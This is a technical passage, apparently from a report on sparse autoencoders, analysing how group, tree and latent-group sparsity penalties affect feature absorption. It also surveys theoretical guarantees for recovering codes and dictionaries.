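The proximal operator of a penalty takes a vector of scores $u$ and returns the code that best balances closeness to $u$ against the penalty:

$$\mathrm{prox}_{\lambda\Omega}(u) = \arg\min_{v}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - v\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(v) .$$

Classical sparse coding algorithms alternate between taking a gradient step to reduce the reconstruction error and applying the proximal operator to the result. If the atoms are orthonormal, applying the operator once to the inner products of the input with the atoms gives the optimal code. An SAE has far more atoms than dimensions, so applying it once gives only an approximation.

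For the $\ell_1$ norm, the proximal operator is soft-thresholding, which moves every score toward zero by $\lambda$ and stops at zero:

$$u_i \mapsto \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\max(|u_i| - \lambda,\ 0) .$$

For the group lasso, it is block soft-thresholding, which shortens the vector of each group by $\lambda\omega_g$ and preserves its direction:

$$u_g \mapsto \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\lambda\,\omega_g}{\|u_g\|_2},\ 0\right) u_g .$$

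A group shorter than $\lambda\omega_g$ becomes zero as a whole. A group that survives keeps the ratios between its members.

The tree norm has overlapping groups, so it is less obvious that a simple formula exists. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, proved that applying block soft-thresholding once to each group gives the exact answer, provided that every group comes after the smaller groups inside it. The computation therefore runs from the leaves of the tree to the root:

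$$\mathrm{prox}_{\lambda\Omega} = \mathrm{prox}^{g_m} \circ \dots \circ \mathrm{prox}^{g_1},$$

where $g_1$ is a leaf and $g_m$ is the group of the root.

Take a parent score of 3 and a child score of 4, with $\lambda = 1$ and unit weights.

1. The leaf group contains only the child. Soft-thresholding reduces 4 to 3, which gives $(3, 3)$.
2. The root group contains both latents and has length $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$. Shortening it by 1 multiplies both values by 0.764, which gives about $(2.29, 2.29)$.

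Starting with the root instead would give $(2.4, 3.2)$ and then $(2.4, 2.2)$, which is not the minimum. The leaf-to-root order works because the amount the leaf step subtracts depends only on the direction of the smaller group's values. The root step multiplies all those values by the same factor, which leaves their direction unchanged, so the leaf step remains correct. Like soft-thresholding, the computation takes a number of operations proportional to the number of latents.

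The table compares the norms on this pair. The latent group lasso has weights 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, and its last entry follows from a formula by Yan and Bien.

| Norm | Groups | Possible supports | Penalty on (3, 4) | Code after the proximal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | {P}, {C} | any | 7 | (2, 3) |
| Group lasso | {P, C} | both or neither | 5 | (2.40, 3.20) |
| Tree norm | {P, C}, {C} | neither, P alone, both | 9 | (2.29, 2.29) |
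| Latent group lasso | {P}, {P, C} | neither, P alone, both | 7.07 | (2.15, 2.87) |

The tree norm removes 1.71 from the child and 0.71 from the parent. Yan and Bien point out that the norm shrinks latents more when they are deep in a hierarchy, since a child can reach zero either in its own step or in its parent's. With unit weights, a latent five levels down belongs to five groups and loses some of its value in each. The latent group lasso shrinks each latent only once. Choosing the weights more carefully can reduce the tree norm's extra shrinkage, but it makes the method more complicated.

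### Why general overlaps are harder

The one-pass method requires any two groups to be either nested or disjoint. For the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} and the scores $(3, 4, 3)$, thresholding {1, 2} first gives $(2.40, 2.47, 2.32)$, and thresholding {2, 3} first gives $(2.32, 2.47, 2.40)$. Both results are wrong, because the problem has a single solution and is symmetric between latents 1 and 3. The correct solution is about $(2.32, 2.53, 2.32)$. When {1, 2} is thresholded first, the later step on {2, 3} shrinks latent 2 but not latent 1. This changes the direction of the values in {1, 2}, so the amount already subtracted from that group is no longer correct.

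One remedy is to repeat the steps with corrections until the result settles. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) reviews two others. If the norm measures each group by its largest absolute value instead of its Euclidean length, the proximal operator can be computed by solving a network-flow problem, for which efficient algorithms exist. Variable splitting works for either kind of norm. It gives each group its own copy of its latents, then repeatedly thresholds the copies separately and pushes them toward agreement.

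For the latent group lasso, Obozinski and colleagues similarly make one copy of each latent for every group that contains it, which turns the problem into an ordinary group lasso with more variables. The copies of a latent have the same atom, so the proximal step alone does not solve the problem and the algorithm still has to iterate. Yan and Bien found an exact method with a fixed number of steps for hierarchies in which each latent has at most one child, but they knew of none for general trees.

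Iteration is a greater burden for an SAE than for a regression, which is solved once per dataset. An SAE must compute a code for every token, and a training run may cover billions of tokens. This favours disjoint groups and trees, even where features have several parents.

### What absorption costs under each norm

The following comparison of the norms is this report's own calculation. It uses the parent and child from the previous section, the input $p + c$, and unit weights throughout. As before, $\delta$ is the degree of absorption. With atoms of length one, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. The penalty for an input of $p$ alone is the same in each case.

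| Norm | Separate ($\delta = 0$) | Half absorbed ($\delta = 0.5$) | Absorbed ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 2.00 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Group lasso, both latents in one group | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| Tree norm | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.83 |
| Latent group lasso, groups {P} and {P, C} | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.41 |

The $\ell_1$ norm favours full absorption, with a penalty of 2 for the separate code and 1.41 for the absorbed one. The group lasso penalizes the two codes equally if both latents belong to the same group, but gives the same penalties as the $\ell_1$ norm if they belong to different groups. Adding an $\ell_1$ term to the group norm, as in *C-HiLasso*, restores the incentive to absorb even when the latents share a group, with penalties of 3.41 for the separate code and 2.83 for the absorbed one.

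With equal weights, the latent group lasso is identical to the group lasso here, so it gives the separate and absorbed codes the same penalty. The penalties remain equal until the weight of the pair exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ times the weight of the parent. Above that threshold, the separate code has a slightly lower penalty. When the pair's weight is 2, the penalty is 2.73 for the separate code and 2.83 for the absorbed one.

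Only the tree norm gives the separate code a clearly lower penalty than the absorbed one. The group that holds both latents contributes 1.41 to either code, but the child's own group contributes 1 to the separate code and 1.41 to the absorbed one. The child latent must fire more strongly to carry the parent's direction as well, and the tree norm counts that extra strength again in the child's own group.

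The middle column shows that this advantage is incomplete. Under the tree norm, the lowest-penalty code has $\delta$ of about 0.31 and a penalty of 2.30. The parent latent then fires at 0.69 on $p + c$, although the parent feature has strength 1, because a small $\delta$ lowers the parent's value by $\delta$ and raises the child's value by only about $\delta^2/2$. Some absorption therefore reduces any penalty that rises in proportion to small increases in the parent's value. Raising the weight of the child's own group to 4 reduces $\delta$ to about 0.14, but it also shrinks the child latent more whenever it fires. On this calculation, the tree norm can replace a silent parent latent with one that fires too weakly, which helps someone who uses the latent as a detector more than someone who reads its value as a strength.

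The tree norm penalizes the absorbed code heavily only because the absorbing latent sits below the parent. Suppose the dictionary has several trees, and the latent with its atom along $p + c$ is the root of another one. That latent then belongs to a single group, and encoding the input with it gives a penalty of 1.41. The penalty is 2.41 for the separate code and 2.30 for the best partly absorbed code within the parent's tree. If the two roots have the same weight, the separate code's penalty is always higher than that of the code using the other root, by exactly the weight of the child's own group. Increasing that weight discourages absorption within the tree but strengthens the incentive to use the other root.

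Having few roots can discourage this escape. A root that carries a merged direction can't also represent a general feature, and losing that feature may increase the reconstruction error by more than the escape reduces the penalty. A single tree, in which every latent descends from one root, also prevents the simplest form of the escape, but a merged latent can still sit near the top, where few groups contain it. The calculation covers one input with two features of equal strength, so it can show what the penalty favours but not what a full training run will produce.

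### Why a group norm ignores the choice of atoms

The tie under the group lasso reflects a general property. The $\ell_2$ norm depends only on the length of a vector, and rotating a vector does not change its length. Let $D_g$ be the matrix whose columns are the atoms of group $g$, and let $R$ be any rotation. Then

$$(D_g R^{\top})(R z_g) = D_g z_g \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|R z_g\|_2 = \|z_g\|_2 .$$

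Replacing the atoms by $D_g R^{\top}$ and the values by $R z_g$ therefore changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. A group norm can favour a subspace, but it cannot identify which directions within it correspond to features.

For example, if the atoms $p$ and $c$ form one group, they can be replaced with the rotated atoms $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p - c)/\sqrt{2}$. The rotated pair codes the input $p + c$ as $(1.41, 0)$ and the input $p$ as $(0.71, 0.71)$, so the penalties are 1.41 and 1, the same as for the original atoms. Yet neither rotated latent detects the parent feature, and the second is zero on $p + c$. None of these values is negative, so the usual ban on negative values in SAE codes does not rule out the rotated atoms.

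If the atoms need not be perpendicular, the group lasso penalty does differ between some choices of atoms, but not in a helpful way. As the table showed, it is lower for the half-absorbed atoms than for the separate ones, because atoms that are tilted toward a common input can each reconstruct part of it.

SASA, the block method of Dalili and Mahdavi, has this limitation by design. It selects blocks by the length of their scores and adds no penalty for the individual values inside a selected block. This removes the $\ell_1$ incentive to cover a ring or a plane with many narrow atoms. The meaningful unit is therefore the block, and a single latent within it may be an arbitrary axis. Dalili and Mahdavi measure absorption for families of concepts such as months and colours by scoring the whole block's contribution to the reconstruction, which does not depend on the choice of axes.

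This trade-off is reasonable for a feature with several dimensions, such as months arranged in a ring, which have no natural pair of axes. It suits a hierarchy less well, because "starts with S" and "short" are different concepts and an analyst wants a latent for each. The tree norm treats the two latents differently because the child has its own group.

### Adding the norm to the loss or building it into the encoder

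The support rules above describe codes that exactly minimize the penalized loss. An SAE's encoder produces the code in one pass, without computing that minimum for each input, so the effect of a structured norm depends on where the designer puts it.

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that the usual SAE encoders correspond to a single step of a sparse-coding algorithm. Start from a code of zero, take one gradient step on the reconstruction error, and apply a proximal operator. Replacing the fixed matrix and offset in this step with learned ones gives

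$$z = \mathrm{prox}_{\lambda\Omega}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) .$$

The proximal operator now serves as the activation function. If the code must be nonnegative, the $\ell_1$ norm gives a ReLU with its threshold at $\lambda$, and a limit of $k$ active latents gives TopK. A penalty on the number of active latents gives JumpReLU, which sets scores below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the $\ell_1$ case becomes the plain ReLU, so the sparsity penalty in an ordinary ReLU SAE affects the code only through training.

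The same is true if a designer keeps the ReLU and adds a tree norm to the loss. The ReLU zeroes a latent based only on that latent's own score, so if the parent's score is −0.2 and the child's is 4, the code is $(0, 4)$. The tree norm adds 8 to the training loss for this input but does not change the code, and the penalty is no longer applied after training.

Training does not reliably correct the violation either. The ReLU passes no gradient to a latent that is off, so this input does not raise the parent's score. If the parent were slightly active, the tree norm would push its value down, as it does every value. The norm helps only by pushing the child's value down slightly harder when the parent is off. Its slope with respect to the child's value is 2 in that case, compared with 1.8 when the parent is at 3 and the child at 4. Whether the parent fires depends mostly on the reconstruction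 error and on other inputs.

*Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders* (Allerbo and Jörnsten, 2021) describes a related weakness of gradient descent, which does not produce exact zeros from a lasso penalty, whereas a proximal step does. Suppose the penalty is the absolute value of a parameter, the parameter is at 0.05, and each step has size 0.1. Gradient descent moves the parameter back and forth between −0.05 and 0.05. The proximal step, soft-thresholding, moves it to 0 and leaves it there. Allerbo and Jörnsten penalize network weights, while an SAE penalizes latent values and gets its zeros from the activation function. Even so, a group norm in an SAE's loss may similarly make the values in an unneeded group small without making them zero together.

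Using the structured proximal operator as the activation function enforces the group or tree structure on every input, including those unseen in training. Block soft-thresholding switches off a whole group when the norm of its score vector is below a threshold. The leaf-to-root operator does the same for branches of a tree. A child could still be active without its parent if the parent's score were exactly zero, but this has probability zero when the scores are continuously distributed.

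That guarantee assumes that values can be negative, as they can in regression. For the scores $(-1, 4)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the leaf-to-root operator returns about $(-0.68, 2.05)$, so the parent is active with a negative value. If the code must be nonnegative, the minimum is $(0, 2)$, and the child is active without its parent. The nonnegativity constraint adds zeros that the groups did not produce. It can also set some members of an active block to zero, although the operator still switches off whole blocks. Zhu and colleagues recommend allowing negative values because, they argue, the constraint splits opposite concepts, such as male and female, between two latents when one signed latent could represent both. Their AbsTopK encoder keeps the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values.

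A gate enforces the rule directly. For a tree, the encoder can multiply the child's value by 1 if the parent is active and by 0 otherwise. For blocks, SASA keeps the $s$ blocks with the longest score vectors and sets the others to zero, which is the block version of TopK. The gate does not shrink the values it keeps, so it does not itself add a reward for shifting value from a parent to a child.

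However, a gate controls only which latents are active, so a parent latent at 0.01 satisfies the tree rule as well as one at 1, and the child's atom can still contain nearly all of the parent's direction. The encoder also has to learn scores that open the gate on the right inputs. If the parent's score is wrongly zero, the gate also turns off a correctly active child, and the reconstruction loses both features.

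### Who chooses the groups

In statistics, the analyst chooses the groups from prior knowledge. Jenatton and colleagues (2009) give a procedure that takes a list of the supports that should be possible and finds the smallest set of groups that produces them. For variables on a square grid with rectangular supports, the number of rectangles grows with the square of the number of variables, but the number of groups needed grows only with the square root of the number of variables.

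If an overlapping-group norm allows two supports, it also allows their intersection. An analyst who wants to select pairs of neighbours from variables arranged in a row must therefore accept single variables too, because the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} share variable 2. The latent group lasso suits this case better because its supports are unions of groups.

With a learned dictionary, the designer fixes only the shape of the structure, and training determines the atom at each position. Mairal and colleagues learned a tree-structured dictionary from small patches of natural images and found that atoms near the root captured broad, smooth patterns, while children often looked like sharper variants of their parents. They remark that training can organise atoms to fit an arbitrary structure. This is encouraging for SAEs, but it also means that an orderly tree of atoms is weak evidence that the data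 contain the same tree.

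## What the penalties guarantee when the dictionary is known

Suppose the atoms are known and an activation has the form $x = Dz^\star + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the atoms, $z^\star$ is the true code and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Statisticians and signal-processing researchers have closely studied whether a structured penalty recovers the support of $z^\star$ in this setting. Their results describe the best case for an SAE, which has the harder task of learning the atoms as well.

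The theorems give three kinds of guarantee. Exact recovery means that the method returns $z^\star$ when there is no noise. Consistency means that the probability of selecting the right groups approaches 1 as the number of observations grows. An error bound limits the distance between the estimated code and $z^\star$ under noise, but the estimate may still have the wrong support.

In a regression, each observation adds a row to $D$. In an SAE, the rows of $D$ correspond to the entries of one activation, so the sample size $n$ is the activation's dimension, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small. More tokens help with learning the atoms, but they don't make a given token easier to decode. With the dictionary fixed, structure lets an activation of a given dimension hold more active latents before it becomes unclear which latents are active.

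### Counting the possible supports

Take a dictionary of 24,576 latents with 120 active on each input. If any 120 latents may be active together, naming the support takes

$$\log_2 \binom{24576}{120} \approx 1{,}090 \text{ bits}.$$

If the latents form 4,096 blocks of six and 20 blocks are active, there are still 120 active latents, but naming the support takes only

$$\log_2 \binom{4096}{20} \approx 179 \text{ bits}.$$

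Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, use such counts to bound the number of measurements that recovery needs. Compressive sensing is the recovery of a sparse vector from a small number of linear measurements, and here the measurements are the entries of the activation. They start from a theorem by Blumensath and Davies about random matrices. If $m$ supports of $K$ latents are possible, the matrix preserves the squared length of every allowed code to within a fraction $\delta$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, provided that

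$$n \ge \frac{2}{c\,\delta^2}\left(\ln(2m) + K \ln\frac{12}{\delta} + t\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. Structure reduces only the first term in the brackets. For $\delta = 0.1$, that term falls from about 756 to 125 when the 120 latents come in blocks, while the second stays at about 575. A sixfold saving in bits therefore roughly halves the bound. The factor in front is $200/c$, so the theorem shows how the requirement scales but can't establish that 768 entries are enough for 120 latents. An SAE's atoms are not random either.

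Requiring every active latent's ancestors in a tree to be active also reduces the number of possible supports. In a binary tree, at most $4^{K+4}/(Ke^2)$ supports of $K$ latents meet this requirement, provided $K$ is at least $\log_2$ of the dictionary's size. For 120 latents, identifying one of these supports takes at most about 238 bits, however large the dictionary. The number of measurements needed for recovery is therefore proportional to $K$, whereas without the tree structure it is proportional to $K\log(N/K)$ for a dictionary of $N$ latents. The saving shrinks as latents have more children. With up to ten children each, the limit rises to about 548 bits, and a parent such as "starts with S" could have hundreds.

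Baraniuk and colleagues tested the prediction on piecewise cubic signals, using wavelets, which are building blocks of different scales that form a tree. For signals of length 1,024, tree-based recovery was nearly perfect with $3K$ measurements, while the standard algorithm, CoSaMP, needed $5K$. Doubling the signal's length increased the number of measurements CoSaMP needed by about $K$ but didn't change the number needed for tree-based recovery.

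The guarantee applies to an algorithm that repeatedly replaces its estimate with the nearest code whose support is a tree. It does not apply to the tree norm. An encoder with a tree gate is closer to this algorithm than the tree norm is, but it makes only one pass.

### Error bounds for groups

Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, ask when the group lasso estimates a code more accurately than the lasso. They call a code $(g, k)$ strongly group-sparse if $g$ groups, containing at most $k$ latents in total, cover its support. For $m$ disjoint groups and $p$ latents, their bounds on the squared error, which hold with probability at least $1 - \eta$, are of the order

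$$\frac{k + g\ln(m/\eta)}{n} \quad \text{(group lasso)}, \qquad \frac{\|z^\star\|_0 \ln(p/\eta)}{n} \quad \text{(lasso)}.$$

The lasso's bound contains a logarithm for every active latent, because noise could make any single latent look active. The group lasso's bound contains a logarithm for every active group instead. Noise spread over several latents is also less likely to make a whole group look active.

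With equal-sized groups and no noise, the corresponding sample sizes are on the order of $k + g\ln(m/g)$ and $\|z^\star\|_0\ln(p/\|z^\star\|_0)$. In the example with 20 blocks, these expressions equal about 226 and 639, but the sample sizes also depend on constant factors the theory does not specify.

In a simulation with 512 variables, Huang and Zhang placed 64 nonzero values in 16 groups of four and took 192 slightly noisy measurements. In one run, the relative error was 0.34 for the lasso and 0.04 for the group lasso. The group lasso also had a lower average error over 100 runs.

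A smaller upper bound on the group lasso's error doesn't prove that it is better than the lasso, since the lasso might do better than its own bound. *A Selective Review of Group Selection in High-Dimensional Models* (2012) describes later work that uses lower bounds on the lasso's error to show that the group lasso is better when the groups match the signal.

### Exact recovery and block coherence

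Random matrices are convenient for theory, but nobody can efficiently check whether a particular large dictionary preserves the lengths of all sparse codes. Coherence is easier to compute. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, extend it from atoms to blocks. If the atoms within each block are perpendicular, let $\mu$ be the largest cosine between a direction in one block and a direction in another. In the absence of noise, minimizing the group norm among all exact reconstructions recovers every code with $s$ active blocks if

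$$s < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

Eldar and colleagues define block coherence as $\mu$ divided by the block size, so their formula looks different. If atoms within a block overlap, an extra term makes the condition stricter.

The same condition guarantees success for a greedy algorithm that adds one block at a time, and its first step shows where the formula comes from:

1. Let $M$ be the length of the strongest active block's values. Projecting the activation onto that block gives a score of at least $M - (s-1)\mu M$, because each of the other $s-1$ active blocks can cancel at most $\mu M$.
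2. An inactive block receives at most $\mu M$ from each of the $s$ active blocks, so its score is at most $s\mu M$.
3. The first score is larger if $(2s-1)\mu < 1$, which is the condition above.

After each step, the algorithm recomputes the values of the chosen blocks and subtracts their contribution. The remainder is still a combination of the true blocks, so the same argument applies to the next step.

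An SAE encoder that scores every block once has no such correction. If it scores blocks by projection and keeps the top $s$, the weakest active block must score higher than every inactive one. By the same calculation, this requires $s < \tfrac12(1 + r/\mu)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the weakest active block's length to the strongest's. A tenfold difference in strength makes the condition much harder to meet, although a learned encoder may do better than projection.

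Dalili and Mahdavi include the coherence condition in their model of activations. It is demanding. Twenty active blocks require $\mu$ below $1/39$, or 0.026. But when $N$ blocks of $d$ perpendicular atoms share $n$ dimensions, averaging the squared overlaps between all pairs of blocks shows that

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{Nd - n}{n(N-1)}} .$$

For 4,096 blocks of six in 768 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.087, so the condition can hold for at most six active blocks, or 36 active latents. The same calculation for 24,576 separate latents gives a limit of 14. Blocks therefore raise the best possible guarantee, but it is still far below 120 active latents. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may succeed well beyond these limits, though this theorem would not explain why.

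### Testing the bound on absorption

If the atom for the child direction $c$ has absorbed the parent direction $p$, it points along $p + c$, and its cosine with the parent's atom is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. When the two atoms belong to different blocks, the limit is $\tfrac12(1 + 1.41) \approx 1.2$, so the bound permits only one active block in the entire dictionary.

If the child's atom is $c$ alone, it represents only what the child adds to its parent. This residual has a cosine of zero with the parent's atom, so the pair no longer limits the number of active blocks. Two siblings that have each absorbed their parent have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, which again permits only one active block, but their residuals can be orthogonal, which would remove that limit too.

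Partial absorption is less damaging. For an absorption degree $\delta$, the cosine with the parent is $\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. Two active blocks are within the bound if this cosine is below $1/3$, which requires $\delta$ below about 0.35. The code with the lowest tree-norm penalty in the previous section had a $\delta$ of about 0.31, just within this limit. But absorption can also occur when coherence is low. The atom of the "short" latent was nearly perpendicular to the "starts with S" direction, yet the latent absorbed that direction by firing strongly.

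Successful recovery also does not mean that absorption is absent. If the dictionary contains the absorbed atom, the input $p + c$ has an exact code in which only the child latent is active. The bound covers this case, so minimizing the $\ell_1$ norm returns that code and leaves the parent inactive. The theorem guarantees the correct code for the given atoms, and when those atoms are absorbed, the correct code shows absorption as well. A guarantee against absorption must therefore concern how the atoms are learned.

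If the parent and the absorbed child are in one block, and the designer replaces their two atoms with an orthogonal basis for the same plane, their overlap no longer counts toward $\mu$. The theorem then guarantees that the correct block is chosen, but an analyst still needs the original atoms to tell parent from child.

### Selecting the right groups under noise

Consistency results usually rest on an irrepresentable condition, which limits how well the active atoms can imitate an inactive one. *Consistency of the group Lasso and multiple kernel learning* (2007) gives such a condition for disjoint groups. Its strict form is sufficient for selecting the right groups and its weak form is necessary. Obozinski and colleagues extend this to the latent group lasso, whose groups may overlap. In their Theorem 23, the condition for every inactive group $g$ is

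$$\left\|\Sigma_{gJ}\,\Sigma_{JJ}^{-1}\,\alpha_J\right\|_2 \le \omega_g \quad \text{(necessary)}, \qquad \left\|\Sigma_{gJ}\,\Sigma_{JJ}^{-1}\,\alpha_J\right\|_2 < \omega_g \quad \text{(sufficient)}.$$

Here $J$ is the set of latents in the active groups, and $\Sigma$ contains the inner products between atoms, divided by $n$. The vector $\alpha_J$ gives the direction and strength of the penalty's shrinkage on each active latent. This shrinkage leaves an error in the reconstruction, and the left side measures how much of that error the atoms of group $g$ could remove. The group stays inactive if this amount is smaller than its weight $\omega_g$.

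For example, let $p$ and $c$ be active with equal strength, and let an inactive atom have a cosine of 0.6 with each. Under the $\ell_1$ norm, the left side is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$, which exceeds the weight of 1, so the lasso cannot reliably exclude the extra atom. If $p$ and $c$ form one group of weight 1, the left side falls to 0.85 and the strict condition holds. The common choice of weighting groups by the square root of their size raises the left side back to 1.2. Grouping helps here only because it penalizes the pair less than two separate latents.

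The theorem guarantees that, with probability approaching 1, every group the method selects is a true one. The method can still miss true groups, and Obozinski and colleagues construct a case in which it always misses one. Recovering the exact set of groups also requires assuming that the support fills the active groups and that the division of the code among them is unambiguous.

Overlap makes the condition harder to meet even when all atoms are perpendicular, because an inactive group may share latents with an active one. If each group in a hierarchy contains a latent and its ancestors, two siblings five levels down share four ancestors. With square-root weights, the left side for the inactive sibling can reach $2$, compared with a weight of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, before counting any correlation between atoms.

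Theorem 23 also assumes that $\Sigma$ is invertible and that the number of latents stays fixed while $n$ grows. An SAE has more atoms than dimensions, so its $\Sigma$ is never invertible, and the theorem does not apply to the full dictionary.

For overlapping-group norms, including the tree norm, Jenatton and colleagues prove that the code is unique if every pair of latents shares a group, even when $\Sigma$ is not invertible. A single tree meets this condition because the root's group contains every latent, so its code is unique even in an overcomplete dictionary. A forest of several trees does not meet it, since latents in different trees share no group.

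Under suitable conditions, such a norm consistently estimates the hull of the true support, which is the smallest allowed support that contains it. For a tree, the hull adds all missing ancestors. If a word such as "short" is present and its parent feature is absent, the norm still selects the parent. The tree rule thus avoids the false negatives of absorption but introduces false positives wherever the assumed hierarchy has exceptions.

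*The Non-Overlapping Statistical Approximation to Overlapping Group Lasso* (Qi and Li, 2022) replaces the overlapping groups in the group lasso penalty with disjoint ones, for regressions that may have more variables than observations. Each new group contains the variables that belong to exactly the same original groups, and its weight is the sum of those groups' weights. Qi and Li prove that the new penalty matches the original in estimation error and support recovery. It is also much faster to compute.

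In a tree, however, no two latents belong to exactly the same groups, so the substitute is a weighted $\ell_1$ norm, which is $|z_P| + 2|z_C|$ for a parent and one child. On the input $p + c$, this penalty is 3 for the separate code and 2.83 for the fully absorbed code, so it favors the absorbed code, whereas the tree norm favors the separate one. A substitute with the same error rates in regression therefore need not keep the preference that discourages absorption.

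### When the assumed groups are wrong

Huang and Zhang's bound for the group lasso contains $k$, the number of latents in the selected groups, whether or not all of them are needed. If only one latent is needed in each of the 20 active blocks, the sample-size formulas give 226 for the group lasso and 142 for the lasso. If two are needed, the group lasso figure stays at 226 and the lasso figure rises to 257. Ignoring constants, the group lasso with blocks of six therefore starts to require fewer samples than the lasso at about two needed latents per block. Huang and Zhang regard the group lasso's disadvantage when groups contain unneeded latents as inherent in the method, because a penalty strong enough to suppress noise also biases the values throughout a selected group.

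They showed this loss in simulations that again used 64 nonzero values among 512, but assumed groups of 16, so that the 16 active groups contained 256 variables. In one run, the group lasso's error was 0.67 and the lasso's was 0.36. Averages over 100 runs also favoured the lasso. Unequal group sizes can also hurt the group lasso, even when the grouping is correct. When half the groups were large and half had a single member, it did worse than the lasso if all the active groups were single variables.

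An SAE designer who fixes the block size in advance runs both risks, since some features may need one direction and others several. Training can reduce the mismatch by rearranging the atoms to fill the blocks, but it may also put unrelated features in the same block.

With overlapping groups, poorly chosen weights can have the same effect as wrong groups. For example, when equal weights make the parent's group {P} redundant, the latent group lasso almost surely never selects the parent alone, even if that is the true support. For some sets of groups, such as {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, Obozinski and colleagues show that no fixed weights make every union of groups recoverable.

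If the true code is close to a tree-shaped one, the error of Baraniuk and colleagues' algorithm grows roughly in proportion to the distance between them. For an arbitrary code, the algorithm needs as many measurements as unstructured recovery, and its error still depends on how well a tree-shaped code can approximate the true one. For instance, to include a child that occurs without its four ancestors, a tree-shaped code must use five of its $K$ latents. If there isn't room for all five, the best tree-shaped code may leave the child out.

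## What is guaranteed when the dictionary must be learned

An SAE must learn both the atoms and the codes from the activations alone. It can therefore reconstruct its inputs well with few active latents and still have the wrong atoms. Some theorems give conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. Others describe the dictionary with the lowest loss, which may not be the one that generated the data.

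### Many dictionaries fit the same activations

If the activations are the columns of a matrix $X$ and their codes are the columns of $Z$, exact reconstruction means $X = DZ$. For any invertible matrix $A$, the dictionary $DA^{-1}$ with the codes $AZ$ reconstructs $X$ equally well. Some of these changes are harmless, such as reordering the latents, but others mix features. Sparsity rules out most mixtures because $AZ$ usually has many more nonzero entries than $Z$.

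The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If the spark exceeds $2m$, no activation has two different codes with at most $m$ active latents each. The difference between two such codes would have at most $2m$ nonzero entries, and $D$ would map it to zero, so the atoms at those entries would be dependent. Any 769 atoms in 768 dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most 769 and the condition can hold for up to 384 active latents. The coherence condition allows only 14, but the spark condition gives no guarantee when activations are noisy, and nobody can check it efficiently for a large dictionary.

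A large spark makes the codes unique once the atoms are known, but it does not make the atoms unique. Suppose the data contain only the activations $p$ and $p + c$ from the parent-and-child example. The dictionary with atoms $p$ and $c$ fits them exactly, and so does the absorbed dictionary with atoms $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, which uses fewer active latents. The atoms in each dictionary are linearly independent, so both dictionaries meet the spark condition. Making the atoms unique requires a further assumption about which features occur together.

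*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) states a recovery theorem without such an assumption. Its ordered SAE puts the latents in a fixed order and trains the first latent alone, the first two, and so on, to each reconstruct the input as well as possible. According to the theorem, minimizing the loss recovers the true atoms in order if the spark exceeds $2m$, the true codes are nonnegative and the features are ranked by frequency.

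The pair $p$ and $c$ is a counterexample. Let $p + c$ occur with probability $q$ and $p$ alone with probability $r$. With the true atoms, the first latent represents $p$ and leaves an average error of $q$. If the absorbed atom $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ comes first and $p$ second, the first latent leaves an average error of $r$. Both dictionaries reconstruct everything with two latents, so the absorbed one has the lower loss whenever $q$ is larger than $r$. An ordering can remove ambiguity about which latent is which, but the theorem cannot rule out absorption without an extra condition.

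### Which latents can coexist at a minimum

Local identifiability is weaker than uniqueness, requiring only that no small change to the true dictionary lowers the loss. Gribonval and Schnass (2010) derived a condition for it when the dictionary forms a basis, without assuming how the data arose. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) adapts this condition to the $\ell_1$ loss of an SAE with nonnegative codes, assuming that each input gets its best possible code.

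For two latents, let $\theta$ be the angle between their atoms and $m_2$ the average value of the second latent over the data. At a local minimum,

$$-\cos\theta \ \text{ must lie between the smallest and largest values of } \ \frac{z_2}{m_2} - 1 \ \text{ on inputs with } z_1 = 0 .$$

The same must hold with the latents exchanged. Three cases show the effect:

- Two independent, sparse features pass at any angle. While the first is off, the second still varies from zero to at least twice its average, so the interval covers everything from −1 to 1.
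- A parent and a child fail unless their atoms are identical. Whenever the parent is off, the child is off too, so the interval shrinks to the single value −1.
- An absorbed pair passes. The parent latent is off on $p + c$ while the child latent fires, so the interval runs from −1 to a positive number and contains the required −0.71.

Splitting a parent into mutually exclusive children passes for the same reason absorption does. The full condition covers all latents at once and requires a vector of cosines to lie in the convex hull of the codes seen while one latent is off. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be a minimum.

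Leaving the child out of the dictionary also distorts the parent. A related condition on the reconstruction error makes the best atom for "dog" tilt toward the missing "labrador" direction, even when the two directions are perpendicular. Extra width does not help under this loss, because a dictionary with one atom per activation is then among the best solutions. Peng and colleagues' more favourable result for wide dictionaries assumes no $\ell_1$ penalty.

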